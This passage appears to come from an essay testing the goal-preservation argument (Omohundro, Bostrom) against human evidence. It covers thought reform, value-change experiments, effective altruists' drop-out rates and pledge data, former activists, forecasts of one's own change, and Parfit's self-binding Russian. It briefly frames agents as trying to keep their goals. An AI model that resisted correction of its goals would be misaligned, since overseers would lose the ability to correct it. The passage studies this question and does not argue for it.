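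The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied a more intense programme, which the Chinese authorities called thought reform. In Hong Kong he interviewed 25 Westerners who had been in Chinese prisons and 15 Chinese who had left the country. The prisoners had confessed repeatedly, and Lifton thought guilt, shame and anxiety made them feel that an old self had died and a new one had been born. Some defended their captors when they were released, but hardly any of the Westerners remained converts.

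Such cases helped persuade Kelman that the contrast between public conformity and private acceptance was too simple. People who had been through thought reform had changed their beliefs and were not just pretending. But they had not fitted the new beliefs into their own values, and they still depended on outside support, which the Westerners lost when they left the country. Kelman called this kind of change identification.

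*Coercive Persuasion* mentions ample evidence that indoctrination succeeded with parts of China's population. But those people went on living among others who professed the same views, so we can't tell from them what would have happened without that support. We can't tell from Lifton's Chinese interviewees either, because they had left China, and people who leave are more likely to be those on whom the indoctrination failed.

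### Gentler attempts to change values

Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change* (2011), explain why a single push so rarely lasts. They think of values as central schemas, mental frameworks through which people interpret events. People remember what fits their schemas and forget or reinterpret what doesn't. An event can still shift a value by either of two routes:

- On the automatic route, something in the environment activates a value without the person noticing. In their example, a woman from a collectivist culture has just moved to an individualist one, and her flatmate invites her to a spa. Because the invitation is in the local language, it brings pleasure to mind when she might otherwise have thought about the cost.
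- On the effortful route, something makes a person think about why a value matters. Many people have never needed reasons for their values, so looking for them can unsettle the value. People who already have good arguments tend not to change.

By either route, the change is temporary by default, because the old schema takes over again afterwards. For the change to last, the woman must hear the new language every day, or the challenge must recur in the same direction, though a single event may be enough if it prompts a lot of thought, for example in a long discussion with friends. Bardi and Goodwin expect direct persuasion to meet more resistance over values than over ordinary attitudes, because values are closer to people's idea of who they are.

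Most experiments have tested only the temporary part of this account. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments, most of them on university students. The effects were mostly small to medium. In one experiment, students saw a made-up ranking of values attributed to their peers and wrote about why those peers might care so much about the top value. The students then rated that value as more important and the opposing values as less important.

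Only two of the 25 experiments checked whether a change lasted for weeks. In one, Israeli students spent half an hour on exercises such as recalling a time they had helped someone and writing an essay to persuade others that benevolence matters. Four weeks later, they still rated self-transcendence about 0.43 standard deviations higher than a comparison group did. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical participant scored higher than about two-thirds of the comparison group. In the other, a Japanese researcher asked people to imagine how they would feel if they lived up to each of their values. Ratings rose immediately, but after three months the rise persisted only for protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues suspect that political messages in Japan at the time reinforced some of these values. They also warn that journals may not have published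 experiments that failed.

Participants also usually report their values to the same researchers who have just had them praise benevolence. This resembles the condition in Kelman's study in which the speaker was watching. Someone who would give a wrong answer about a line to avoid spoiling Asch's results might well rate helpfulness higher for the same reason.

Broockman and Kalla (2016) avoided this problem in a study of prejudice against transgender people in Miami. Canvassers talked with voters at their doors for about ten minutes. They asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether this helped them see what transgender people go through. Canvassers talked with a comparison group about recycling. All 501 people who came to the door had already joined a series of online opinion surveys that seemed unrelated to the visits. The researchers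 tracked their views by including the relevant questions among dozens of others in those surveys.

The conversations raised scores on a scale of warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points. For comparison, Americans' average warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The effect lasted at least three months. Support for a law against discrimination did not differ between the groups until six weeks after the conversations, when the survey defined the word "transgender". Support was then 0.36 points higher on a seven-point scale among people who had had the conversations. When participants watched an advertisement attacking such laws, support fell in both groups, but the gap remained.

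A journal retracted an earlier article by other researchers that had reported lasting effects from similar canvassing on gay marriage, so Broockman and Kalla's result is the more important one. It comes close to meeting Kelman's condition for internalisation, since nothing in the surveys reminded people of the canvasser. Internalisation would also explain why so little pressure was enough. The canvassers asked people who resented unfair judgement to apply that feeling to someone else, not to adopt a new value, so a voter could become much kinder to transgender people without gaining a new final goal. Broockman and Kalla say they can't be certain that taking another person's perspective caused the change.

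### Old values coming into the open

All these studies look for people who seem to conform and then revert. Public opinion can also shift dramatically and permanently without anyone's values changing. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. He used the idea to explain why almost everyone was surprised when communist governments in Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989.

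Suppose that all ten workers in an office privately hate the government, but differ in how many others must protest before they dare to. One will protest alone, two need to see two others, and the remaining seven need three, four, and so on up to nine. One person protests, and nobody joins. Then, after a bad week, one of the workers who needed two others decides that one is enough. That makes two protesters, which is enough for the other worker who needed two. The third protester brings in the worker who needed three, and so on until all ten are protesting. Public opposition has gone from 10% to 100%, although the workers all want what they wanted before.

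An observer who relied on public statements would conclude that nine people had been converted. Some of the lasting changes in political surveys could also partly reflect people revealing views they already held. Some Americans who told an interviewer that they had come round to gay rights, for example, may have supported them all along. People can also start hiding their views. After a revolution, loyal supporters of the old government may join the celebrations because showing their loyalty has become dangerous, which makes their values seem to have changed.

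Kuran also thinks that long periods of preference falsification can change private opinion. If nobody dares to argue against a policy, people who grow up hearing only its defence may never think of the objections. Intimidation could produce sincere values this way, but it would take a generation and happen mostly in the young.

### Wants that survive without an audience

Threats and rewards have the worst record of changing values. They get most people to do what the group or captor wants, but few prisoners in Korea still wanted it after release. Unanimous groups have a mixed record. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, cite a study by Levitan and Verhulst in which political attitudes stayed changed after people faced a group that unanimously disagreed with them. In their own experiment with 58 people, 38% of those who took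 part in a group discussion changed their opinion on a local issue, compared with 8% of those who only read opposing information.

The best evidence of change in what people want in private comes from conversations in which they draw on their own experience, but it covers only one attitude over three months. Living for years among people with different values probably has a stronger effect, as the study of the Bennington women suggests, but their husbands and friends often shared their politics, so few of them faced Kelman's hardest condition. To show convincingly that an adult acquired a new final goal under pressure, a study would need private measurements from before the pressure began and from years after the group had gone, and none of these experiments or prisoner studies has both.

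## How many committed altruists stay committed

Giving What We Can asks people to pledge 10% of their income to highly effective charities until they retire. New pledgers are about 30 on average. They are in some ways a better test of whether goals last than prisoners or converts are, because they pledge voluntarily and a database records many of their later gifts. The organisation is part of effective altruism, a movement that took shape around 2010 and whose members use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to help others as much as possible. Some members choose their careers for this purpose, and others give money, often to charities like Anna's that hand out malaria nets.

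Members of the movement worry about value drift, and several have tried to measure it. They measured the drop-out rate rather than value drift itself. The drop-out rate is the share of a committed group that has stopped acting on the commitment by a given date. Their figures for periods of about five years range from under 5% to over 70%, mainly because they studied different people and counted different things.

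### Friends, surveys and a retreat

In *Empirical data on value drift*, Joey Savoie (2018) looked at 38 people he had met during his first year in the effective altruism movement, about five years earlier. All of them had called themselves effective altruists for at least six months and had acted on it, for example by signing the pledge or running a local group. Savoie judged 16 of them to be roughly as committed as someone who donates half their income, including some who worked long hours for organisations in the movement. He judged the other 22 to be roughly as committed as someone who donates a tenth. Five years later, 7 of the 16 and 14 of the 22 had fallen below their earlier level. Savoie did not count switching causes as a drop in commitment.

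Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, quotes a later remark by Savoie that about three-quarters of the seven had only moved down to the 10% level, so about two of the 16 fell below it. In all, 21 of the 38 people (55%) were doing less than before, but only about 16 (42%) were doing less than a 10% donor. Savoie could include only people he had kept in touch with, and he thinks he tends to drift apart from those who leave, so the losses among everyone he met may have been higher.

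The movement's regular survey covers far more people but tracks them less reliably. By Todd's account, about 1,500 people took it in 2014, and 885 of those who took it in 2018 said they had joined in 2014 or earlier. Wildeford uses comparisons like this in *EA Survey 2018* to estimate that about 60% of members stay for four to five years. The estimate could be too high, because some of the 885 may not have taken the survey in 2014, or too low, because other members may still be giving but have stopped filling in surveys.

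Wildeford also matched people by email address, which gave a much lower figure. Of those who gave an address in 2015, 16% used the same one in the 2017 survey and 15% in the 2018 survey. In the conclusion, Wildeford describes the 16% as a four-to-five-year figure, but the surveys were only two and three years apart. Of those who gave an address in 2017, only 27% reappeared a year later. A movement losing nearly three-quarters of its members in a year is hard to believe, so most of the missing people must have changed their address, left it out or skipped a survey.

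Todd, who ran the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, looked for groups whose members he and his colleagues could trace by name. He counts people as having dropped out only if they no longer engage with the movement and no longer do work that its members commonly consider high-impact. He found these drop-out rates:

| Group | People | Years | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early team of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 | 17 | 9 | 3 (18%) |
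| Speakers at a 2014 retreat | 24 | 6 | 1 (4%) |
| Everyone else at the retreat | 45 | 6 | 9 (20%) |
| People who made major career changes on 80,000 Hours' advice | about 27 | about 2 | 0 |

These groups are very small, so one drop-out among 24 speakers is compatible with a true drop-out rate of up to about 20%. Also, 20 of the 24 were working for organisations in the movement by 2020. Someone whose salary, colleagues and friends all come from one movement would find it hard to leave, even if she no longer cared much about its aims.

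A person's status can also change again after the count. In 2018 a commenter on Savoie's post tried to find out what had become of the 2011 team and could find nothing about several members. By 2022 one of them was back at the Centre for Effective Altruism. The commenter had listed another member as running strategy for the movement's London group, but two years after that comment this person hardly identified with effective altruism.

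Todd concluded that social ties matter a great deal. He guessed that about 10% of the 500 or so people who were most engaged and had the closest ties to other members would reduce their involvement or leave over five years. He guessed 20% for the 2,000 most engaged people, 30% for enthusiasts without such close ties, and 40% for pledgers who did little else in the movement. He expected the rate over the following five years to be half to three-quarters as high.

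He made these guesses assuming that the movement would continue in roughly its existing form, and he noted that it had not yet had a major scandal. Two years later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the movement's biggest donors, collapsed. These guesses may therefore be too low for the years that followed.

### A formula for pledgers' donations

Giving What We Can's own database allows a much larger test. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, calculated what share of pledgers recorded any donation in each year after they signed. He pooled people who had pledged between 2013 and 2023 and fitted this curve:

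P(t) = c + (y₀ − c) × (1 − r)^t

P(t) is the share of pledgers who record a donation t years after pledging. The share is 59.4% in the first year (y₀) and eventually settles at 27.8% (the floor, c). The gap between the share and the floor shrinks by 48.0% each year (the decay rate, r).

The share recording a donation starts at 59.4%, which is 31.6 percentage points above the floor of 27.8%. After one year 52% of that gap is left, or 16.4 points, so the share is 44.2%. After five years about 3.8% of the gap is left (0.52⁵), so the share is only 1.2 points above the floor.

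| Years since pledging | Gap remaining | Share recording a donation | Change since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 59.4% | – |
| 1 | 52% | 44.2% | −15.2 points |
| 5 | 3.8% | 29.0% | −15.2 points |
| 10 | 0.1% | 27.8% | −1.2 points |

The share of pledgers recording donations falls as much in one year as in the next four combined, and then hardly falls at all. If it had kept falling at its initial rate, by about a quarter of what was left each year, it would be only 3% after ten years.

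This might mean that commitment grows firmer with time, but the same curve would appear if nobody's commitment ever grew. Suppose that of every 1,000 pledgers, 278 are sure to donate every year, 406 never record a donation, and the other 316 donate at first but have a 48% chance of stopping each year. Together, these groups fit Whitfield's formula exactly. The third group shrinks until almost everyone still recording donations is someone who was never going to stop. In that case, a member of the third group who had donated for five years would still have a 48% chance of stopping in the next year, and pledgers would not be an example of people settling into a goal.

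The formula also doesn't follow individuals. If three people take turns giving, each donating every third year, only one of them records a donation in any given year, although none has dropped out. Many people could stop after ten years of giving, as Anna did, and the formula would still seem to imply that hardly anyone stops so late, as long as a similar number of lapsed donors came back each year.

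Whitfield uses the curve to predict what a pledger will give over 35 years, assuming about $8,500 for each year in which they record anything. About two-thirds of the predicted total falls more than ten years after the pledge, a period for which he has no data. He thinks the share of pledgers who record donations could drop again. Todd feared that mortgages and children might cause a second wave of losses when people were in their thirties. But the typical pledger signs at 30, so the oldest data already cover many people's thirties, and there is little sign of a second wave so far.

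Giving What We Can's previous evaluation, for 2020 to 2022, was more optimistic. It found that the average amount recorded per pledger did not fall over time, because those who stayed gave more each year and made up for those who stopped. This was good reason to expect the money the organisation raised for charities to hold up, but it did not show how many people had kept their commitment. Among more recent pledgers, Whitfield found that the average gift from those who still record donations has stayed roughly level, so it no longer makes up for those who stop, and the total falls.

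### Pledgers who record nothing

Giving What We Can encourages pledgers to record their donations but does not require it, so some of the 71% missing from its records after five years may still be giving. The records can also overcount donors. Pledgers could record a regular donation, and until recently the database counted it every month unless they cancelled the entry. Anyone who stopped giving but forgot to cancel the entry still appears as a donor. Correcting this would lower the minimum estimate of how many pledgers still give.

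To find out what the others were doing, Whitfield first surveyed a sample of pledgers about their donations in 2023. Only about 10% of those with no recorded donations replied. Of the 48 who did, 28 said they had given to highly effective charities. The gap between real and recorded gifts averaged $4,500 per person. If that held for all of the roughly 5,300 pledgers with nothing on record, Giving What We Can would have missed almost $25 million in a single year. Whitfield found this implausible and suspected that people who had kept their promise were much more willing to answer.

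He therefore followed up with 50 of the people who had not replied, emailing all of them and also messaging 25 on LinkedIn. Six reported how much they had donated to highly effective charities in 2023, and all six reported zero. Two more said they had given something but did not say how much.

From this, Whitfield estimates how many pledgers really gave in 2023. About 35% of those who had pledged before that year recorded a donation. If nobody gave among those who ignored the first survey, then only about 5% of the remaining 65% gave, which adds 3 points. The total is 38%, which he rounds to about 40%. (One sentence in the evaluation gives 40% as the share who did not donate, but the calculation shows that it is the share who did.)

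The estimate depends heavily on a few replies. If the two people who gave no figure count as donors, and the eight who replied are typical of those who ignored the first survey, the share of pledgers who gave rises to about 53%. If the 48 original respondents were typical of everyone with no recorded donations, it would be 73%. The true figure is probably nearer the bottom of this range, because people dislike admitting to a charity that they have broken a promise to it.

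Even a figure of 38% does not mean that the other 62% of pledgers have lost the goal they had when they signed. Four in ten recorded nothing in their first year, so many of them may never have started. Most of the people who answered the follow-up survey said they meant to donate in future or did not have enough income. By their own account, they are like Anna when she needs the money for the mortgage or resolves every January to start again. Whitfield warns that people who still intended to keep the pledge were probably more likely to reply, and that a meaningful proportion of those who did not reply may have abandoned it.

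The survey also asked only about highly effective charities. A man who now gives a tenth of his income to the hospice that looked after his mother would count as giving nothing. He may have a new final goal, or only a new belief about where his money does the most good.

### Why people fall away

Savoie talked to many of the people in his sample who had lost their commitment. Most had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic long term. He found no single cause, but many had been through a big change, such as starting work after university, moving to another city, marrying or having children.

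In interviews with 18 people in the movement, 15 mentioned losing touch with the community as a reason they or others might leave, 12 mentioned competing values, and 10 thought that starting a family could make someone less interested, or already had. Some also described conflicts with the community. One knew a man who had left because he decided effective altruists were elitists who did not care about normal people.

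Only three of the 18 said they had become significantly less committed themselves. One of them had moved away from a city with many effective altruists and found that "different parts of me took over". After moving back and hearing what others were working on, this person felt they were doing nothing good with their own life and became involved again. In Kelman's terms this looks like identification, since the commitment weakened when the person wasn't thinking about their relationships with other effective altruists. Shard theory would explain it slightly differently, as old values becoming active again when the person returned to their old surroundings.

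Other participants said their circumstances had changed their behavior but not their goals. One called having a family "a constraint to the optimization" and denied that it had changed the aim. Another, who had given 10% for ten years, thought people were most likely to lose a value when they burnt out trying to live up to it, because they then have to reject the value to keep believing that they are good. If this is right, a lack of money or energy at first only stops people from acting on their goals, but can eventually change the goals too.

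The interviews are better evidence of what people in the movement believe about value drift than of what causes it. Most participants were unusually involved, and many of their answers were guesses about other people or their own future. The interviewer also worked for an organisation that promotes effective altruism, and some participants hoped to work for one.

Other people can mistake changed circumstances for changed values. A woman who had recently had a baby commented on Savoie's post that effective altruists around her constantly assumed she no longer cared about having a high impact and might want to stay at home, but that nobody asked the baby's father about this. She feared that such assumptions could come true, because people in the movement often hear about jobs and projects informally. If Anna's friends had assumed she was no longer interested once her daughter was born, they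 might have stopped inviting her to the dinners that helped keep her giving.

### Activists of the 1960s

Few effective altruists have been committed for longer than 15 years, so students who joined the American civil rights movement are a better guide to what happens by middle age. *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (McAdam, 1989) compares 212 people who took part in Freedom Summer, a dangerous project that sent volunteers to Mississippi in 1964 to register Black voters, with 118 who applied but did not go. Their applications showed that the two groups had been similar in many ways, and both were already politically active.

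The participants were far more politically active than the others soon after the project, and they remained more active in the long term. They were also more likely to have divorced, and they earned less, partly because many looked for work connected with activism. This is evidence against the popular idea that the radicals of the 1960s gave up their ideals and became yuppies.

But McAdam's comparison does not give a drop-out rate. Suppose participants averaged ten hours a month on politics in the late 1960s and four hours twenty years later, while applicants who withdrew went from five hours to one. The participants would still be well ahead, despite cutting their activity by more than half. McAdam's study also covers only about 29% of the 720 people who went to Mississippi and 49% of the 241 who withdrew, counting those for whom applications exist. Participants who had lost interest in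 politics may have been harder to trace or less willing to reply.

Volunteers who had kept in touch with each other were the most active, which fits Todd's view that social ties help people stay involved. The same pattern would also appear if activism helped people stay in touch, for instance because they kept meeting at demonstrations.

McAdam believed that the project itself had changed people. In his book on Freedom Summer, quoted by Kirkus Reviews, he writes that its events "resocialized and radicalized the volunteers". If so, the volunteers, like the Bennington women, acquired a new outlook when they were young and then held on to it, rather than keeping the goals they started with. Not every intense experience of service has such a large effect. Hamilton College's *Doug McAdam Speaks on the Civic Effects of Teach for America* describes his later study of people who had applied to Teach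 for America, which sends graduates to teach in poor areas. Those who completed the programme scored only slightly higher on civic attitudes than those who dropped out or turned down a place.

Researchers have also asked what former activists believe. *The biographical consequences of protest and activism* (Vestergren, Drury and Hammar Chiriac, 2016) reviews 57 publications on how taking part in protest changes people. In one, Fendrich surveyed former civil rights activists, former members of student government and former students who had avoided politics. Eleven years after their student days, the former activists held more radical views than the others. In related work, Fendrich and Tarleau found that 54% of former activists had academic jobs and another 29% worked in social services or creative occupations. Such jobs may have let them act on their views without going to protests, and would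 have surrounded them with people who agreed.

Fendrich surveyed people only once, so the activists could have been more radical than their classmates before they ever joined a protest. This is a common problem. Vestergren and colleagues found that only six of the 57 publications contained any data from before people took action.

Gerald Marwell, Michael Aiken and N. J. Demerath's dataset, *Dynamics of Idealism*, covers volunteers who registered voters in 1965 for the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which Martin Luther King led. The volunteers filled in questionnaires before the project, soon after it and again in 1982. Vestergren and colleagues list the team's 1987 article among the studies that link activism to more radical, or at least more liberal, views.

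### Whether activity fades faster than conviction

Giving away a tenth of one's income takes money, willpower and organisation that merely believing in it does not, so we should expect people to stop giving before they stop caring. Todd has the impression that people become less active in social movements as they age but keep supporting the same causes, although he had no data on this. The lapsed pledgers who told Whitfield that they still meant to give fit this pattern, as do the German peace activists, who rated the welfare of others as highly in their forties as at 28.

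Activity also seems more fragile because of how researchers measure it. Values surveys measure how much people care, whereas drop-out rates reflect only whether they still act. Suppose Anna donates as long as her concern for distant children outweighs the sacrifice. At 25, her concern is 10 on some scale and the sacrifice is 7. By 35, her concern has slipped to 9, and a child and a mortgage have raised the sacrifice to 10. A values survey would show a 10% fall in her concern, but Giving What We Can would record that she had stopped donating. If a pay rise then reduced the sacrifice to 8, she would start again.

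Some people continue altruistic work after their conviction fades. One of the 18 people interviewed worked on behalf of animals but sometimes felt that their reasons had little to do with animals any more, and were mostly social pressure and a wish to prove something to somebody. In a count of drop-outs, this person would appear as a complete success. The same may be true of some of the retreat speakers who now earn their living in the movement, and of donors who give by monthly standing order without thinking about it.

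Conviction may also fade not long after action does. Savoie distinguishes a change in values from a change in action and expects the first to lead to the second. A commenter replied that it usually happens the other way round, because people work out what they value from what they see themselves doing. This is similar to what the participant described when talking about people rejecting a value they kept failing to live up to. If they are right, a woman who stops giving at 35 because she is short of money might say at 36 that she cares about distant children as much as ever, but at 45 that she was naive at 25. The pledgers who told Whitfield they would give again may be at an early stage of this change, or may just be waiting for a better salary.

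To tell whether people who stop giving have changed their values, researchers would have to ask the same people every few years what they care about and what they give, including after they stop giving. The pledge database records only gifts, and the surveys of peace activists tracked their values but not their giving. Lapsed donors who later earn more would be especially informative, because a lack of money could no longer explain why they don't give.

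## Whether people try to keep the values they have

The goal-preservation argument is about what an agent will try to do, and drop-out rates don't measure whether people tried to keep their goals. Suppose a pledger surrounds herself with committed friends, puts her savings out of reach, and still stops caring at 40. She failed to keep her goal, but she behaved as Omohundro and Bostrom expect. She would be a counterexample only if she had foreseen the change, dreaded it, and neglected an easy way to stop it. If she never suspected she would change, her case shows very little about whether she wanted to stay the same.

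### Changes that people don't see coming

Most people seem to expect their values to stay much as they are. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked 2,717 visitors to a French television programme's website, aged 18 to 68, to rate the importance of ten of Schwartz's values. Some then rated the values again as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years. The researchers averaged the absolute differences between each person's two sets of ratings. They then compared the predictions of people of each age with the memories of people ten years older, so that a 30-year-old's prediction and a 40-year-old's memory both covered the years from 30 to 40.

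People predicted much less change in their values than the older group remembered. The regression coefficient for the gap was 0.46, compared with 0.14 in a similar study of personality and 0.19 in one of preferences, such as favourite foods and best friends. For two groups of equal size, a coefficient of 0.46 corresponds to a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. The coefficient was still 0.34 when the people making predictions were 50 or over. In another study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band they had loved ten years before.

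This would explain why someone who cares about her values might do nothing to protect them. At 25, Anna had a 30% chance of losing her concern for distant children, so dinners with other donors were well worth the $6,000 they cost. If she had put the chance at 5%, her expected loss would have been only $5,000, and she would not have gone.

However, the older group's memories might be wrong rather than the younger group's forecasts. Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, objected that the researchers had not tracked how much their own participants changed. Quoidbach and colleagues did compare their personality results with a separate American panel, in which people's actual scores about nine years apart had a correlation of 0.52. In their own data, the correlation was 0.51 between present and remembered personality and 0.65 between present and predicted personality, so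 the memories look accurate and the forecasts seem to underestimate change. They did not make this comparison for values.

Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, give some reason to doubt people's memory of how much they have changed. They put similar questions about values to 82 British students and 135 students in Macau. The British students remembered an average change of 1.61 points over the past ten years and expected 1.09 over the next ten. The Chinese students remembered 1.18 and expected 1.10. The two groups expected almost the same amount of change but remembered different amounts, which Guo and Spina attribute to the past feeling closer to Chinese people than to British people. The students were about 20, so they were comparing themselves with who they were at about ten. Haas and Omura, whose research Young describes,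 found the illusion in middle-aged Japanese people, though it was weaker than in Americans.

Berreby reports another objection, from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, that people can expect to change without being able to predict how. Suppose a man rates tradition at 4 and thinks his rating is as likely to rise to 6 as to fall to 2. His best single guess is 4, so the researchers would record that he expects no change, although he is sure his rating will change by two points. This can't be the whole explanation, because when Guo and Spina asked the students directly how much their values had changed and would change, on a scale from 1 to 7, the British students' answers averaged 5.10 for the past and 3.83 for the future.

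A better method is to question the same people twice, as Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) did in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, with 155 American college students over a year and 203 graduating students over four months. Averaged over measures of personality, values and quiz performance, the students changed by 0.72 standard deviations more than they had predicted and 0.51 more than they later remembered.

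Some of this "actual" change must be noise, so the true shortfalls are probably smaller. But noise can't explain the direction of the errors, because it raises as many scores as it lowers. On most of the measures, about half the students' scores rose and half fell, but far fewer than half the students had predicted a fall. A separate group had judged that it would be good for nine of the ten values to become more important, so Molouki and colleagues describe the students as neglecting the possibility of decline. This is probably the most useful result for Anna's case, because a donor may well imagine becoming more generous but not imagine caring less.

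Researchers have also used an American panel to check people's predictions of their life satisfaction over nearly a decade. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) found that people underestimated the change. *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) confirmed that the average change was 0.97 points on a ten-point scale, against a prediction of 0.82. But only 36% of people had expected too little change, while 38% were right and 26% had expected too much. So people can underestimate change on average even though most of them don't. Nobody has settled whether the same is true of values.

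People may find it easier to see that others will change than that they will. In *Forever young* (2024), children aged 4 to 11 showed the illusion about themselves but not about other people. Adults can still be wrong about how much people in general change. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Americans expected personality traits to change less over a lifetime than almost any other item on a list that included health and income. In panels covering 166,971 people, the traits changed about as much as many of the other items, or more.

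### Binding a later self

Some people do foresee that they will change, and dread it. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her, and if he loses them, she is to think that he has ceased to exist.

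In middle age, the Russian asks his wife to revoke the document. Normally the person who received a promise can release the person who made it, unless his judgement is clouded, like that of a smoker who has asked a friend to refuse him cigarettes, or Odysseus tied to the mast. But the older Russian is lucid and just wants different things. Parfit thinks his wife might still feel bound, because the young man she made the promise to is no longer there to release her.

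This makes sense on what Parfit calls the Complex View of personal identity, which holds that a person's survival consists in psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting character traits. These connections can be stronger or weaker, and when they become weak enough, we can describe one life as a series of selves. On the rival Simple View, identity is a further fact beyond these connections and holds completely or not at all, so the wife has only ever had one husband.

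In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) objects that Parfit applies his principle to only one side of the bargain. If a promise binds only the self who makes it, the young man has no right to sign away land that will belong to a later self. His wife will have changed over twenty years too, so perhaps she is no longer bound either. These are good objections to the wife's reasoning, but they don't affect the young man's motive. He expects a change that he thinks would be terrible, and he takes an easy way to limit the damage, as the goal-preservation argument predicts.

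He is protecting the gift, though, not his socialism. The document reduces the loss if his ideals fade (L in the earlier rule) but doesn't change the chance that they fade (p). An agent that values its goal only for what it will achieve should be happy with this, since it doesn't need to keep wanting something that is already certain to happen.

Altruists have similar devices. If Anna puts money into a donor-advised fund, an account that can pay out only to charities, she can no longer spend it on herself. If there were a 30% chance that she would lose her concern for distant children and give $100,000 less as a result, the expected loss in donations would be $30,000. Putting $40,000 of that money into a fund beforehand would reduce the expected loss to $18,000. But she could still choose later to give the money in the fund to a local opera house instead of a charity that helps those children.

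A public pledge gives her less protection. No court will enforce it, so it works mainly by making her ashamed to stop, and only if somebody checks. That may produce only what Kelman calls compliance, where she keeps donating after she has stopped caring. Choosing committed friends is the method most likely to preserve the goal itself, and Todd's figures suggest that people with close ties are more likely to stay involved. But most people choose their friends because they like them, so a donor with altruistic friends isn't necessarily trying to protect her values.

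### Moral change as the loss of a person

Many people think in roughly the same way as the young Russian who claimed that he would cease to exist. Across five experiments, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) found that people consider moral traits the most essential part of identity, the self and the soul, with memory lower and basic perception lower still. FORRT's *The essential moral self* lists a successful 2025 replication by Feldman and Wong, which also compared morality with ideology and religion.

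These cases were hypothetical, but Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied real ones. They recruited 248 people through online support groups for the friends and families of patients with three diseases. Alzheimer's disease damages memory, frontotemporal dementia often makes people dishonest, tactless or cold, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly destroys control of the muscles. About three-quarters of the participants described a husband, wife or partner.

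| Average answer, from 1 to 5 | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far the illness impairs daily life | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| How far the patient is still the same person underneath | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |

The diseases were about equally disabling, but relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia were the most likely to feel they had lost the person. When Strohminger and Nichols put all the symptoms into one statistical model, change in moral traits was by far the strongest predictor of a perceived loss of identity (coefficient 0.73). Language problems had a small effect (0.15), and memory loss had no measurable effect.

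The same person reported both the symptoms and the loss, which may have strengthened the link. A wife whose husband has become cruel may call him a stranger out of anger. Still, forgetting a shared life seemed to matter much less than becoming unkind.

The direction of a moral change also affects whether people think someone is still the same person. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, gave 140 people either Parfit's story or a reversed version, in which a young man opposed to socialism binds himself to keep the land and later wants to give it away. They answered on a scale from 1 (he is still the same person) to 7 (he is a different person). The average was 3.63 for the man who gave up socialism and 2.85 for the man who adopted it. Both averages are below the midpoint of 4, so readers leaned toward seeing each man as the same person. According to *Investigating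 the Moral Self*, Prinz and Nichols found that moral change in both directions disrupts identity more than memory loss does, but Tobia's result suggests that people more readily see continuity in a change they approve of.

If people feel this way about their own values, they should have a strong reason to guard them, though not quite the one Bostrom gives. Levine's *The self is moral* summarises research in which people said they would decline an imaginary pill that improved their moral character, because taking it would mean abandoning themselves. Gandhi refuses his pill because it would lead to killings, but someone who refuses to become kinder is turning down a change that seems good by her own values. Unless she just distrusts pills, she is keeping her character because it is hers. A machine that wanted only paper clips would not have that reason to keep its goals.

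### Choosing to become someone else

People also knowingly make choices that will change their values, and becoming a parent is the usual example. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that the ordinary way of making a decision does not work for such choices. The ordinary way is to list the possible outcomes of each option, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and choose the option with the highest total.

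Suppose Anna is deciding whether to have a child. According to Paul, she can't know what loving and looking after her own child will be like until she does it, so she can't say how much she would value it. Having the child may also change what she cares about most, so it isn't clear whether she should decide by her present preferences or the ones she would have as a mother.

Anna could ask other parents, or look up how satisfied people like her turn out to be. Paul replies that averages may not apply to Anna, and that if she let them override her own point of view, the choice would hardly be hers. Paul accepts that people can know that being eaten by a shark would be bad without experiencing it, but thinks parenthood is not so clear. Paul suggests that Anna ask whether she wants to discover who she would become.

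This seems right about the parts of Anna's life that she values for how they feel, but it is less convincing about the nets. At 32, Anna can estimate how many fewer nets she would pay for as a mother, and that loss doesn't depend on how motherhood feels. So she can know quite well how bad the change would be by one of her present values, and have the child anyway.

Bostrom would say that some other present value must outweigh it, such as a wish to become someone who loves a child. Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), doubts that such changes always start from a value the person already has. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she suspects that classical music is worth loving. She doesn't love it yet, and may have to promise herself a treat to get through a symphony. She wants to acquire a value she only partly understands, rather than an easy mark or a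 cultured image, and she would be disappointed if she finished the course with the same tastes.

Callard calls this process aspiration, and the reasons behind it "proleptic", because they anticipate a value the person doesn't yet fully grasp. She also thinks Paul overstates the importance of a single moment of choice. Anna might spend years looking after her nieces, talking to her partner and imagining a family, and by the time she is pregnant she would already have learned to care about some of what parents care about.

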